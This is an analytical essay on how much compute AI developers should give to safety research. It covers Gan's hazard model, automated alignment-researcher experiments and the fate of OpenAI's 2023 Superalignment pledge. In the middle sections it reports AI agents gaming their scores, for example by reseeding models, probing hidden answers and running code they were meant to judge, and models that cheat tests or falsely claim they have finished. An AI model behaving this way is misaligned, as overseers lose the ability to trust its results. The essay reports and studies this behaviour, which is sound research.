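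A ceiling on the monthly hazard can rule out the best date to start a pause. With tripled productivity and fading knowledge, no 12-month pause of this kind keeps the hazard below 0.0492 a month, because a pause at the start would have to last 35.5 months. With a looser ceiling of 0.15, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the developer learns too little to keep the final models under the ceiling, and if it starts later, the hazard has already exceeded it.

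Gan's condition supports a much weaker version of Bostrom's advice, mainly because the two models make different assumptions about how dangerous it is to hold a powerful system while studying it. In Bostrom's model, a pause before deployment is harmful because people go on dying of age and disease, at a rate that leaves the average person about 40 more years to live. In Gan's scenario, the final model is itself dangerous during the pause. At the end of a full-speed takeoff, its state risk is 0.6 a month, which over one month would mean a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

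A developer would therefore need to have a reliable way to contain the finished system in order to pause as late as Bostrom recommends. Some of the safety research has to come before the pause, when only weaker models are available.

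## How well does compute buy safety research, and how much hangs on the answer?

A developer can count the chips it gives to safety research, but nobody has measured how much danger that research removes. Amodei's view that better models have made safety research far more productive is, as Gan puts it, a reason for optimism, but it doesn't give regulators a number they can use. A direct measurement would track how fast particular safety work lowers the hazard that assessors attribute to an AI model. Gan lists that rate among the data needed to test the hazard model's predictions.

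The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents do safety research, and from company data on how well compute substitutes for researchers.

### Nine copies of Claude and one score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision. This problem imitates a future in which people have to train AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model stands in for the people and labels training examples, often wrongly. A larger model learns from those labels, and the copies of Claude look for a training method that makes the larger model better than the small one.

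The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers. It is 0 if the larger model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. On a task of judging which chat replies people prefer, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. They used about 800 hours of agent time and $18,000 of compute and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. Each agent started with a vague research direction, then chose its own ideas, ran its own experiments and shared the results on a forum.

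If the two people worked eight-hour days for a week, they put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The costs were probably closer. At $150 an hour, which Anthropic paid safety researchers in a later experiment, those hours would cost about $17,000. The agents produced a much better result on this task for similar money.

The method only partly carried over to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

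Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but according to Wen and colleagues it had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tried in production. They suspect they extracted the model's own preferences too crudely, and that a better attempt might work.

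The agents also gamed the score. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the larger model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some trained the same model with many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed.

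The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that used them. Even so, the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test, and 0.97 is probably too high. The results on mathematics and code are a better guide, because there the researchers adjusted only the method's settings.

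### Why a score favours compute

An automatic score lets a developer run hundreds of attempts at once and keep the best without anyone reading the failures. The attempts in this experiment also needed little compute, since each training run took less than two hours on small models. Anthropic says it chose the problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation".

Suppose instead that a researcher needed a day to judge each result. Ten researchers could then judge ten results a day. Once the agents produced more than that, extra chips would only add to the results waiting to be judged, and α in Gan's formula would be close to zero. Anthropic expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift in this way, from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

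The closest thing to a replication shares two authors with the first experiment, so it isn't independent. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents one alignment failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents, which ran on the newer Claude Opus 4.8, tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five public tests for each failure. They could not copy a stronger model's behaviour or use test data, and methods that damaged the small model's general abilities didn't count.

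Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, their best method also improved the score on a test they had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than the first experiment provided, probably because the agents had to improve their scores on several tests at once. When they worked on only one test, the results didn't generalise.

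Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures the researchers worked on. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with an average of 20 percent for the human proposals, but the agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only about 20 percent. The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

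The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips that trained the small models. One researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap on simulated conversations. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. Both figures cover only the ten failures in the study. In the main experiment, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

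None of these scores can be converted into safety knowledge, S. A method that closes 85 percent of the gap on deception leaves 15 percent of that failure, equivalent to halving it 2.7 times. But if the ten failures made up half of the danger from a strong model, removing all ten would only halve the danger, adding 0.69 to S, and the agents could not improve their scores any further.

Chen and colleagues recognise this problem for new or very rare failures, which have no tests. They also expect some failures to show up only when an AI system works on its own for days, which would make every attempt slow and expensive. They worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability. In Gan's model, this would mean that σ falls as models improve, the opposite of what Amodei expects.

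### How well chips can replace researchers

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. Here, it is the percentage by which companies increase their compute per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. Compute and people are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other.

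Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for AI research in general, with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic equation is

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. But an experiment on a near-frontier model needs more compute as frontier models grow, so they also ran a version that counts how many such experiments a company can run instead of counting its chips. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and researchers look like near-perfect complements.

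The data are too weak to choose between these results. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because that estimate holds the number of frontier experiments constant. The data also don't separate safety research from other research.

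The α implied by the elasticity depends on who does the thinking. If people do it and chips only run their experiments, an elasticity of zero means that extra compute soon stops helping, so α is close to zero. If the two inputs start with equal weight, doubling compute with the same staff raises research output by about 47 percent at an elasticity of 2.58, and by 41 percent at an elasticity of exactly 1. The 41 percent figure matches Gan's α of one half.

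If AI systems are the researchers, extra compute can be used to run both more researchers and more experiments. Doubling both doubles the research effort, whatever the elasticity, so α could be close to 1. It would be lower if the agents duplicated one another's work. In the first Anthropic experiment, agents that started without separate directions quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

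*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers a value in between. It assumes that a 1 percent increase in cognitive labour raises research effort by 0.7 percent, because wages make up about 70 percent of research and development spending. On that assumption, α would be about 0.7 if chips supplied only the cognitive labour, and about 0.3 if they supplied only everything else.

These differences matter a great deal in Gan's scenario. The table applies Gan's equations to a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, with the extra compute coming from customers. Risk at full speed is 75 percent in every row, and half of safety learning still needs no dedicated compute.

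| α | What would produce it | Learning multiplier | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only people or time limit the research | 1.00 | 75% |
| 0.3 | Chips supply everything except cognitive labour | 1.19 | 66% |
| 0.5 | Gan's assumption | 1.35 | 58% |
| 0.7 | Chips supply only cognitive labour | 1.55 | 49% |
| 1 | AI systems do the work without duplication | 1.95 | 33% |

The share of safety learning that needs no dedicated compute matters as much as α. If that share were nine tenths, the risk would be 72 percent even with α at one half.

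The two estimates by Whitfill and Wu also bear on whether the share or the amount of compute matters. Counting frontier experiments fits Gan's share law, while counting raw chips, as the basic equation does, fits the amount law. Those 27 observations aren't enough to settle this question either.

People may also have to keep doing some of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour as a possible bottleneck, since AI agents may be able to help with only parts of the research process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by treating research tasks as complements, so the tasks only people can do limit how much the others can speed up research. If people must do a fifth of a project at their usual speed, no amount of compute can make the whole project more than five times as fast.

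### Safety work that is hard to check

Both papers are about AI research in general, and safety research may contain more work that is hard to automate. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, whose results experts can verify (such as proving a theorem), from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree (such as deciding whether tests on a weak model are evidence about a stronger one). Human judgement on fuzzy tasks may be wrong in ways that nobody notices.

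Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in capability research. Capability researchers can train a model and measure its performance, but safety researchers have to infer from indirect tests whether a model would cause a catastrophe, because they can't release a dangerous model to find out.

They worry about this even if the AI agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Developers train agents on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people are worst at spotting. Agents with the same training are also likely to share blind spots. Suppose each of three safety tests has a 10 percent chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the model has a one in 1,000 chance of passing all three. If a single shared flaw causes all the errors, the chance is one in ten.

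A developer that wrongly assumes independence would overestimate its protection by a factor of 100. In Gan's model, that equals 4.6 units of safety knowledge the developer doesn't have, more than the 4.05 needed to meet the risk ceiling. The model can't represent this mistake because S is always real protection. In practice, more compute could produce evidence that is more convincing but wrong, which might lead a developer to release a model too soon.

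Bowkis and colleagues point to current models that misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and 29 percent of the time GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished. They note that such errors are often fairly easy to catch today, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, challenges the assumption that AI capability limits alignment research, which would therefore become more productive as AI becomes more dangerous. Some forecasters rely on this assumption when they predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the assumption is wrong, Gan's σ won't rise much as models improve, and there is less reason to save a pause for the end of the takeoff period.

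The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he suggests starting with work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. AI systems could do a huge amount of this work, and the results could help automate conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate. Anthropic has a similar hope for weak-to-strong supervision, in which a model learns from a flawed teacher. A method that does this well might be used to train agents for fuzzy research, where people are the flawed teachers. The failed trial on Sonnet 4 is a reason for caution, because the method would have to work on the most capable models.

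Automating the crisp work would help even if humans still did the rest. Wen and colleagues say that the field has far more promising directions than researchers, and that every hour spent on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer ones. A researcher who now spends half of each week on crisp tasks could hand those over and double the time spent on fuzzy ones. This gain would come only once, however many more chips were added.

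Another reply is that agents might make up for poor judgement by running enough small experiments to stumble on what a talented researcher would have found by intuition. This seems convincing where a reliable score can identify the successes, but much less so elsewhere. In most sciences, later work corrects early mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone corrects it.

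In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith agrees that capability research may well be inherently easier to automate and says that restraint on capabilities matters even if alignment research can be automated. This supports Gan's decision to make capability research respond more strongly to compute than safety research does.

The evidence also fits the general form of Gan's formula, in which one part of safety learning responds to compute and another doesn't, but it gives no reason to think the two parts are equal. The formula also adds the parts, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If every useful result instead needed both kinds of work, and each kind now took half the time, unlimited compute could at most double the speed of research.

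### Thirteen versions of safety research

Gan tests a fixed policy against 13 possible safety technologies, meaning 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works and how long the danger lasts. One is the baseline, nine change a single assumption, and three combine several changes. The underlying danger of the models stays the same, so the risk at full speed differs from case to case. Apart from the cases in which productivity rises with capability, the law for safety knowledge is

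growth of S per month = σ × f × [ψ + (1 − ψ) × (s ÷ s0)^α × K^β] − δ × pace × S

The factor f sets how productive safety research is. Setting β to one half makes the amount of compute matter as well as the share, which is all that matters when β is zero. The last term makes knowledge fade as capability rises. With δ set to ln 2, half of any initial protection is gone by the end of the takeoff period.

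Capability spillover changes the pace of development instead. In the spillover cases, a unit of safety compute advances capability by as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute:

pace relative to full speed = √[(x + 0.2 × s) ÷ (x0 + 0.2 × s0)]

Some spillover is plausible, because the same kind of agents could search for ways to raise either a safety score or a capability score. A developer that learns to run them well for one purpose has learned something useful for the other. But the figure of a fifth is Gan's assumption.

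In the table, the developer gives safety research 14.5 percent of compute throughout, keeps capability research at 50 percent and leaves customers 35.5 percent. The fourth column shows the reduction in cumulative hazard that these probabilities imply.

| Safety technology | Risk at full speed | Risk with 14.5% safety share | Cut in cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 37% |
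| A quarter of baseline productivity | 97.9% | 96.8% | 12% |
| Half of baseline productivity | 93.5% | 88.4% | 21% |
| 1.5 times baseline productivity | 51.1% | 30.7% | 49% |
| Productivity triples with capability | 77.9% | 62.5% | 35% |
| Half of early knowledge fades | 87.4% | 77.1% | 29% |
| Amount of safety compute counts | 59.2% | 35.2% | 52% |
| Capability spillover | 75.0% | 58.7% | 36% |
| Danger continues at a quarter of its final rate | 95.6% | 84.7% | 40% |
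| Danger continues at its full final rate | 99.98% | 99.3% | 41% |
| Weak productivity, fading and spillover | 98.6% | 98.1% | 8% |
| Half productivity, rising with capability, and fading | 96.7% | 94.5% | 15% |
| Amount counts, with spillover | 59.2% | 36.2% | 50% |

At a quarter of the fitted productivity, a year of research at the usual share removes 23 percent of later hazard instead of 64 percent. Ordinary safety work then offers little protection at full speed. The extra compute still removes 12 percent of the cumulative hazard, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe by barely one percentage point because the remaining hazard is so high that catastrophe is nearly certain anyway.

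If the speed of safety research depends on the amount of compute, the same policy lowers the risk by 24 points, because the research speeds up as the developer adds chips.

Rising productivity makes little difference because Gan adjusts it so that the usual share of compute produces the same total knowledge by the end. But the knowledge arrives later, so the risk at full speed is slightly higher than in the baseline. Fading raises the risk more, since much of what researchers learn from weak models is no longer useful when the most dangerous ones appear.

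The remaining risk depends most on whether the danger continues after the takeoff period. At the end of that period, the full-speed hazard from simply running the final model is about 0.6 a month. If this hazard continues and falls only as ordinary safety research proceeds, it adds almost 7 to the cumulative hazard, five times as much as the whole takeoff period adds. The extra safety compute removes about 41 percent of the combined total, but the remaining risk is still 99 percent. All of Gan's lower figures therefore depend on the assumption that the danger ends when AI overtakes top experts, for example because a well-controlled AI of that kind can help to align its successors.

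### Choosing a share before knowing which version is true

Nobody knows the probabilities of the 13 technologies, so for a regulator who has to set a share in advance, Gan uses a rule called minimax regret, which doesn't need them. A policy's regret is the risk it leaves minus the lowest risk the regulator could have reached by knowing the true technology. The regulator finds each policy's largest regret among the 13 cases and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

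With spillover, for example, the 14.5 percent share leaves a risk of 58.7 percent. An informed regulator could have reached about 53.2 percent, so the regret is 5.4 points. At a quarter of baseline productivity, the regret is zero even though the risk is 96.8 percent, because an informed regulator could not have lowered it.

Gan searched 11,804 combinations of constant shares, in steps of half a percentage point. Every policy had to keep customers' losses within the 11.5 percent service budget and the delay within 12 months under all 13 technologies. If customers can use all the freed compute after the takeoff period, the best choice is the 14.5 percent share in the table. Its largest regret is 5.9 points, in the case where the amount of compute matters and there is spillover. In the ten cases without spillover, its regret is zero to two decimal places.

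The best safety share is stable because the service budget largely determines it. Unless there is spillover, customers lose the same services and new models arrive on the same dates whether safety research is strong or weak, so the same policies fit within the budget in every case. Moving more compute from customers to safety research always lowers the risk, by a lot or a little, so the regulator uses the whole budget. The budget allows a safety share of just under 14.8 percent, and the nearest lower step in Gan's search is 14.5 percent.

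The safety share depends much more on the budget than on the technology. Tripling the budget raises the share to 30.5 percent, and multiplying it by six raises the share to 41.5 percent. If customers can never use more than their usual share of compute, the safety share is 14 percent at the smallest budget, but all of the extra compute comes from capability research, which falls to 41 percent. The largest regret is then 4.9 points, compared with 8.9 points if the regulator took the compute only from customers.

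Spillover causes most of the regret because it reduces what customers lose. At a 14.5 percent safety share, it speeds up capability research by about 2 percent and ends the takeoff period about six days early. Customers get better models sooner, so they lose less than the budget allows. A regulator who knew this could use the difference for more safety research, but one who doesn't has to choose a policy that stays within the budget even if there is no spillover.

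Knowing whether there is spillover would reduce the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, but knowing whether safety productivity is weak would leave it unchanged. This helps an auditor decide what to check first, but it depends on the budget being fixed. A regulator who could choose the budget would want to know how productive safety research is, because the same sacrifice by customers lowers the risk by 17 points in the baseline but by only about one point if the research is a quarter as productive.

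The exercise also holds α and ψ at one half. The automated-researcher experiments and the estimates by Whitfill and Wu bear most directly on these two parameters. Changing them would probably leave the best share near 14.5 percent when the extra safety compute comes from customers, since that compute would still help and the budget would still limit it. But it could change whether the compute should come from customers. Gan finds that an α of 0.2 makes capability research about as good a source as customers, even if customers could use all the compute after the takeoff period. Slowing capability research gives all safety learning more time, including the part that more chips can't speed up.

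## What did OpenAI promise in 2023, and what became of the promise?

The regulator in Gan's exercise chooses a safety share, and the developer keeps to it. Three years before Gan's papers, OpenAI had tried to set a share for itself. In *Introducing Superalignment*, posted on 5 July 2023, the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead a new team called Superalignment, which aimed to solve the core technical problems within the same four years.

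The plan depended on compute replacing people. The team would build an AI system that did alignment research about as well as a human, check that this system was itself aligned, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. The checks included deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's tests caught them. (Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose growth model had treated safety as the work of human scientists, contributed to the post.)

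In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said he hoped to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks in alignment research, so that the people doing the rest could produce 100 or 1,000 times as much. Hiring people is slow, he said, but with AI "all you need to do is buy more GPUs" (the chips that train and run models).

Leike also expected automation to help alignment more than capability research, because alignment is the smaller field and an equal benefit to both would help it more. But the benefit is equal only if both fields get similar numbers of AI researchers. A developer that gives capability research ten times as much compute as safety research, as in Gan's full-speed case, can run ten times as many AI researchers on capabilities as on safety. Leike's argument therefore depends on something like the 20 percent pledge.

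### What the wording left open

The words "to date" limited the pledge to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller part of the total as the company grew. Many people missed this. For example, when Wiblin interviewed Leike for the 80,000 Hours podcast two weeks after the announcement, he introduced the project as getting over 20 percent of OpenAI's computational resources.

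One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much more than its investment in alignment. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, which the pledge would far more than triple. That may well have been true, but it doesn't answer the question, because faster capability growth also raises the danger.

Leike did clarify that "secured" compute meant everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. He also said the compute was for the alignment problem, not necessarily for the Superalignment team, since another team might scale up a method and use most of it.

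The post gave no schedule, didn't define which work counted, and didn't provide for outside checks. One person familiar with the team later told Fortune that OpenAI had never explained whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

Leike told Wiblin that no existing alignment method was ready to run at large scale, and a team can't make good use of chips before it has experiments to run on them. A late start could therefore have been reasonable, but the team soon asked for more chips.

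### What the team received

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team never got close to 20 percent of OpenAI's July 2023 compute, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter, and the team's share was always far below the promised amount. Researchers could request more chips between budgets, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

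The team still published research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Wen and colleagues later gave the problem of supervising stronger models with weaker ones to nine copies of Claude. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Most of the sources said the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated, which left the team without the only person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

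Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had become a lower priority than products. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described an approach that emphasized testing models under development over theorizing about future ones.

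Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented how the team ended. But they took a risk by talking, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened the equity of former employees who criticised it. Leike and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, also supported the main point under their own names. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. The claim of a shortage is therefore well supported, although neither Leike nor Saunders gave a percentage.

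### OpenAI's account

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, they asked what OpenAI was doing to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it was dedicating.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was still keeping its promise to allocate 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman took the same position the next day in a post reproduced by NDTV, which said OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company." Altman's version omits the four years and the words "secured to date", so it sounds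 like a larger promise than the original.

OpenAI is right that it didn't promise all the compute to one team. In the 2023 post, the company said it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told Wiblin the same long before there was a dispute. OpenAI's account of what the compute was for is less convincing. In the same post, the company pledged the compute to aligning superintelligence and described work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, as separate and already under way. If any safety effort counts, OpenAI could meet the target with work it would have done anyway.

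The company could still have kept the original promise if other teams had used the missing compute to work on superintelligence. A figure for those teams' compute would have shown whether it did, but neither Kwon's answer nor Altman's post included one.

A percentage finally appeared in April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew, it found that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. If an old chip did a third of the work of a new one, for example, 2 percent of the chips would provide about 0.7 percent of the computing power. The New Yorker and Fortune may have relied on some of the same people, so their reports may not be fully independent. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covers the investigation's broader findings about Altman.

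The magazine also asked to speak with OpenAI researchers working on existential safety. A representative seemed confused and answered, "That's not, like, a thing." This reply is weak evidence against the idea that several other teams were using the rest of the compute for such work.

### Later promises in other units

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission went to trial in spring 2026, but the trial was poorly suited to determining how many chips one team had received. The judge told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

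OpenAI's newer promises mostly concern money, access and rules. The nonprofit that controls the company committed $25 billion in October 2025 without saying when it would spend the money. Five months later it promised $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The grants are for health research and for softening AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, so very little of the money is likely to produce the kind of safety knowledge in Gan's equations.

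In September 2026, Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with the same access as employees. By November the company had signed agreements with four outside groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of employee-level access.

OpenAI's late-November statement *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI also says it paused training of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Such a pause gives safety research more time, not the additional compute that the 2023 pledge was meant to provide.

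A 20 percent figure also appears in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), but there it measures the extra compute used by new systems for monitoring OpenAI's models. If that overhead applied to all of the company's compute, monitoring would take up a sixth of the new total. Under Altman's 2024 wording, OpenAI could arguably count monitoring as a safety effort and be most of the way to the promised 20 percent without doing any research. Monitoring can lower the hazard while it runs, like the night guard in the earlier example, but it adds to safety knowledge only if researchers learn from what it catches.

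### From a past stock to a share over time

Suppose OpenAI had kept the promise in full, by reserving 20 percent of its July 2023 capacity for superintelligence alignment for all 48 months. If one unit is a month's use of everything the company had in July 2023, the pledge comes to

0.20 × 48 = 9.6 units

Total compute over the same period depends on how fast capacity grows. If it doubles every d months,

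total = (d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(48/d) − 1)

If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the total is 2,207 units and the pledge is 0.4 percent of it. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an estimate that the compute used to train AI models has doubled about that often since the early 2010s. But a company's total capacity may grow more slowly than the largest training runs. If it doubles every year, the total is 260 units and the pledge is 3.7 percent.

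The share starts well above these low averages and falls steeply. If capacity doubles every six months, the reserved chips make up 20 percent of it on the first day, 5 percent after a year and less than 0.1 percent at the end.

The figures are higher if OpenAI had already ordered future capacity, because Leike counted purchase orders as secured. Suppose OpenAI had ordered enough chips to quadruple its July 2023 capacity. Safety research would then keep a 20 percent share until the last of those chips arrived, after one or two years, and its compute would stay constant after that. The table repeats the calculation for different amounts of ordered capacity.

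| Running and ordered capacity in July 2023, relative to running capacity | Pledge as a share of four-year compute, doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no orders) | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 16.7% |

Orders can therefore matter as much as the growth rate, and they have since grown much larger. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to OpenAI lists commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. If OpenAI made the same pledge today and counted its orders, it would promise far more relative to the chips it is running.

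The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the narrowest version of the promise. If its capacity doubles every six months and no orders are counted, by December 2026 it would have 114 times its July 2023 capacity, and the whole pledge would equal about two and a half days of its compute. If capacity doubles every year, the pledge would equal about 27 days. A promise that a developer can keep at the last minute with so little compute doesn't do much to restrain it in the meantime.

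### The shares in Gan's equations

Gan cites the pledge as a forerunner of current proposals but doesn't run it through the model. The next table shows the results of doing so with the learning multiplier and the 18-month takeoff scenario. In every row, capability research keeps half of compute, and safety research and customers share the rest.

| Safety share | Where the number comes from | Learning multiplier | Months to halve later hazard | Risk of catastrophe |
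|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | The pledge as most people understood it | 1.50 | 5.4 | 51% |
| 5% | Gan's usual share | 1.00 | 8.0 | 75% |
| 2% | Upper end of the New Yorker's figure | 0.82 | 9.9 | 83% |
| 1% | Lower end | 0.72 | 11.1 | 87% |

Dedicating 1 to 2 percent of compute to safety instead of 20 percent cuts safety compute by a factor of 10 to 20, but slows learning by a factor of only about 2, because half of the learning doesn't need dedicated compute. If all of it did, learning would slow by a factor of 3.2 to 4.5. The last two rows are also an extrapolation, since Gan never lets the safety share fall below 5 percent, and the scenario describes a later period with far more dangerous models than OpenAI had in 2023.

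A stock pledge needs a separate calculation, because its share keeps falling. With six-month doubling and no orders, the multiplier in month t is

½ + 2^(−t/12)

If the pledge were honoured in full, safety research would start at 1.5 times its ordinary speed, slow to the ordinary speed after a year and end at 0.56 times that speed. Over four years this adds up to 40 months of ordinary learning. A constant share of compute would give 72 months at 20 percent, 48 at 5 percent and 39 at 2 percent, so the pledge gives only slightly more than a constant 2 percent.

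If the amount of compute matters rather than the share, the honoured pledge does even worse against a constant 1 percent. Its fixed set of chips produces 72 months of ordinary learning, while 1 percent of a rapidly growing total produces 82. The pledge clearly beats 1 to 2 percent only if capacity grows more slowly or the orders were large. If capacity doubles every year and there were no orders, the pledge does better under either law.

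For a fast-growing developer, then, the words "to date" could have deprived safety research of about as much compute as the failure to deliver did. A promise of even 5 percent of current compute, renewed every year, would have provided more compute by the end than the original promise.

### What one disputed pledge can calibrate

The pledge gives modellers a rare case in which they can compare an announced share of compute with a reported one. OpenAI did not promise a fifth of its current compute, so dividing the 1 to 2 percent reportedly delivered by 20 percent does not show that it kept only 5 to 10 percent of its promise. Under some readings, the original wording required much less than a fifth of current compute by the time the team ended, ten months after the announcement. The table excludes orders, and including them would raise every figure below the first row.

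| Reading of the pledge | Share of current compute owed in May 2024, doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of current compute | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 stock in every year | 6% | 11% |
| 5% of that stock in every year | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 1–2% of that stock at first, most of the rest in year four | 0.3–0.6% | 0.5–1.1% |

If the New Yorker's figure refers to current compute, the team received at most a third of what the second reading required. Under the third reading it may have received roughly the right amount, and under the last reading it received more than OpenAI had promised. Nobody can therefore show from these numbers alone that OpenAI broke its promise as worded.

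The refused requests for compute are stronger evidence than the percentages. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its chief research bet, yet by several accounts the team couldn't get the chips for experiments it wanted to run. A company that felt bound by the pledge would probably have approved more of those requests, or at least told the team how much compute to expect and when.

This is a good reason for a hazard model to separate the share of compute a company announces from the share that safety research receives. In Gan's equations, the two are always equal. At OpenAI, managers reset the amount every quarter and weighed it against other uses, and it seems to have depended partly on one executive's standing. If Mowshowitz is right about the evaluator agreements, OpenAI delivered less than it announced there too.

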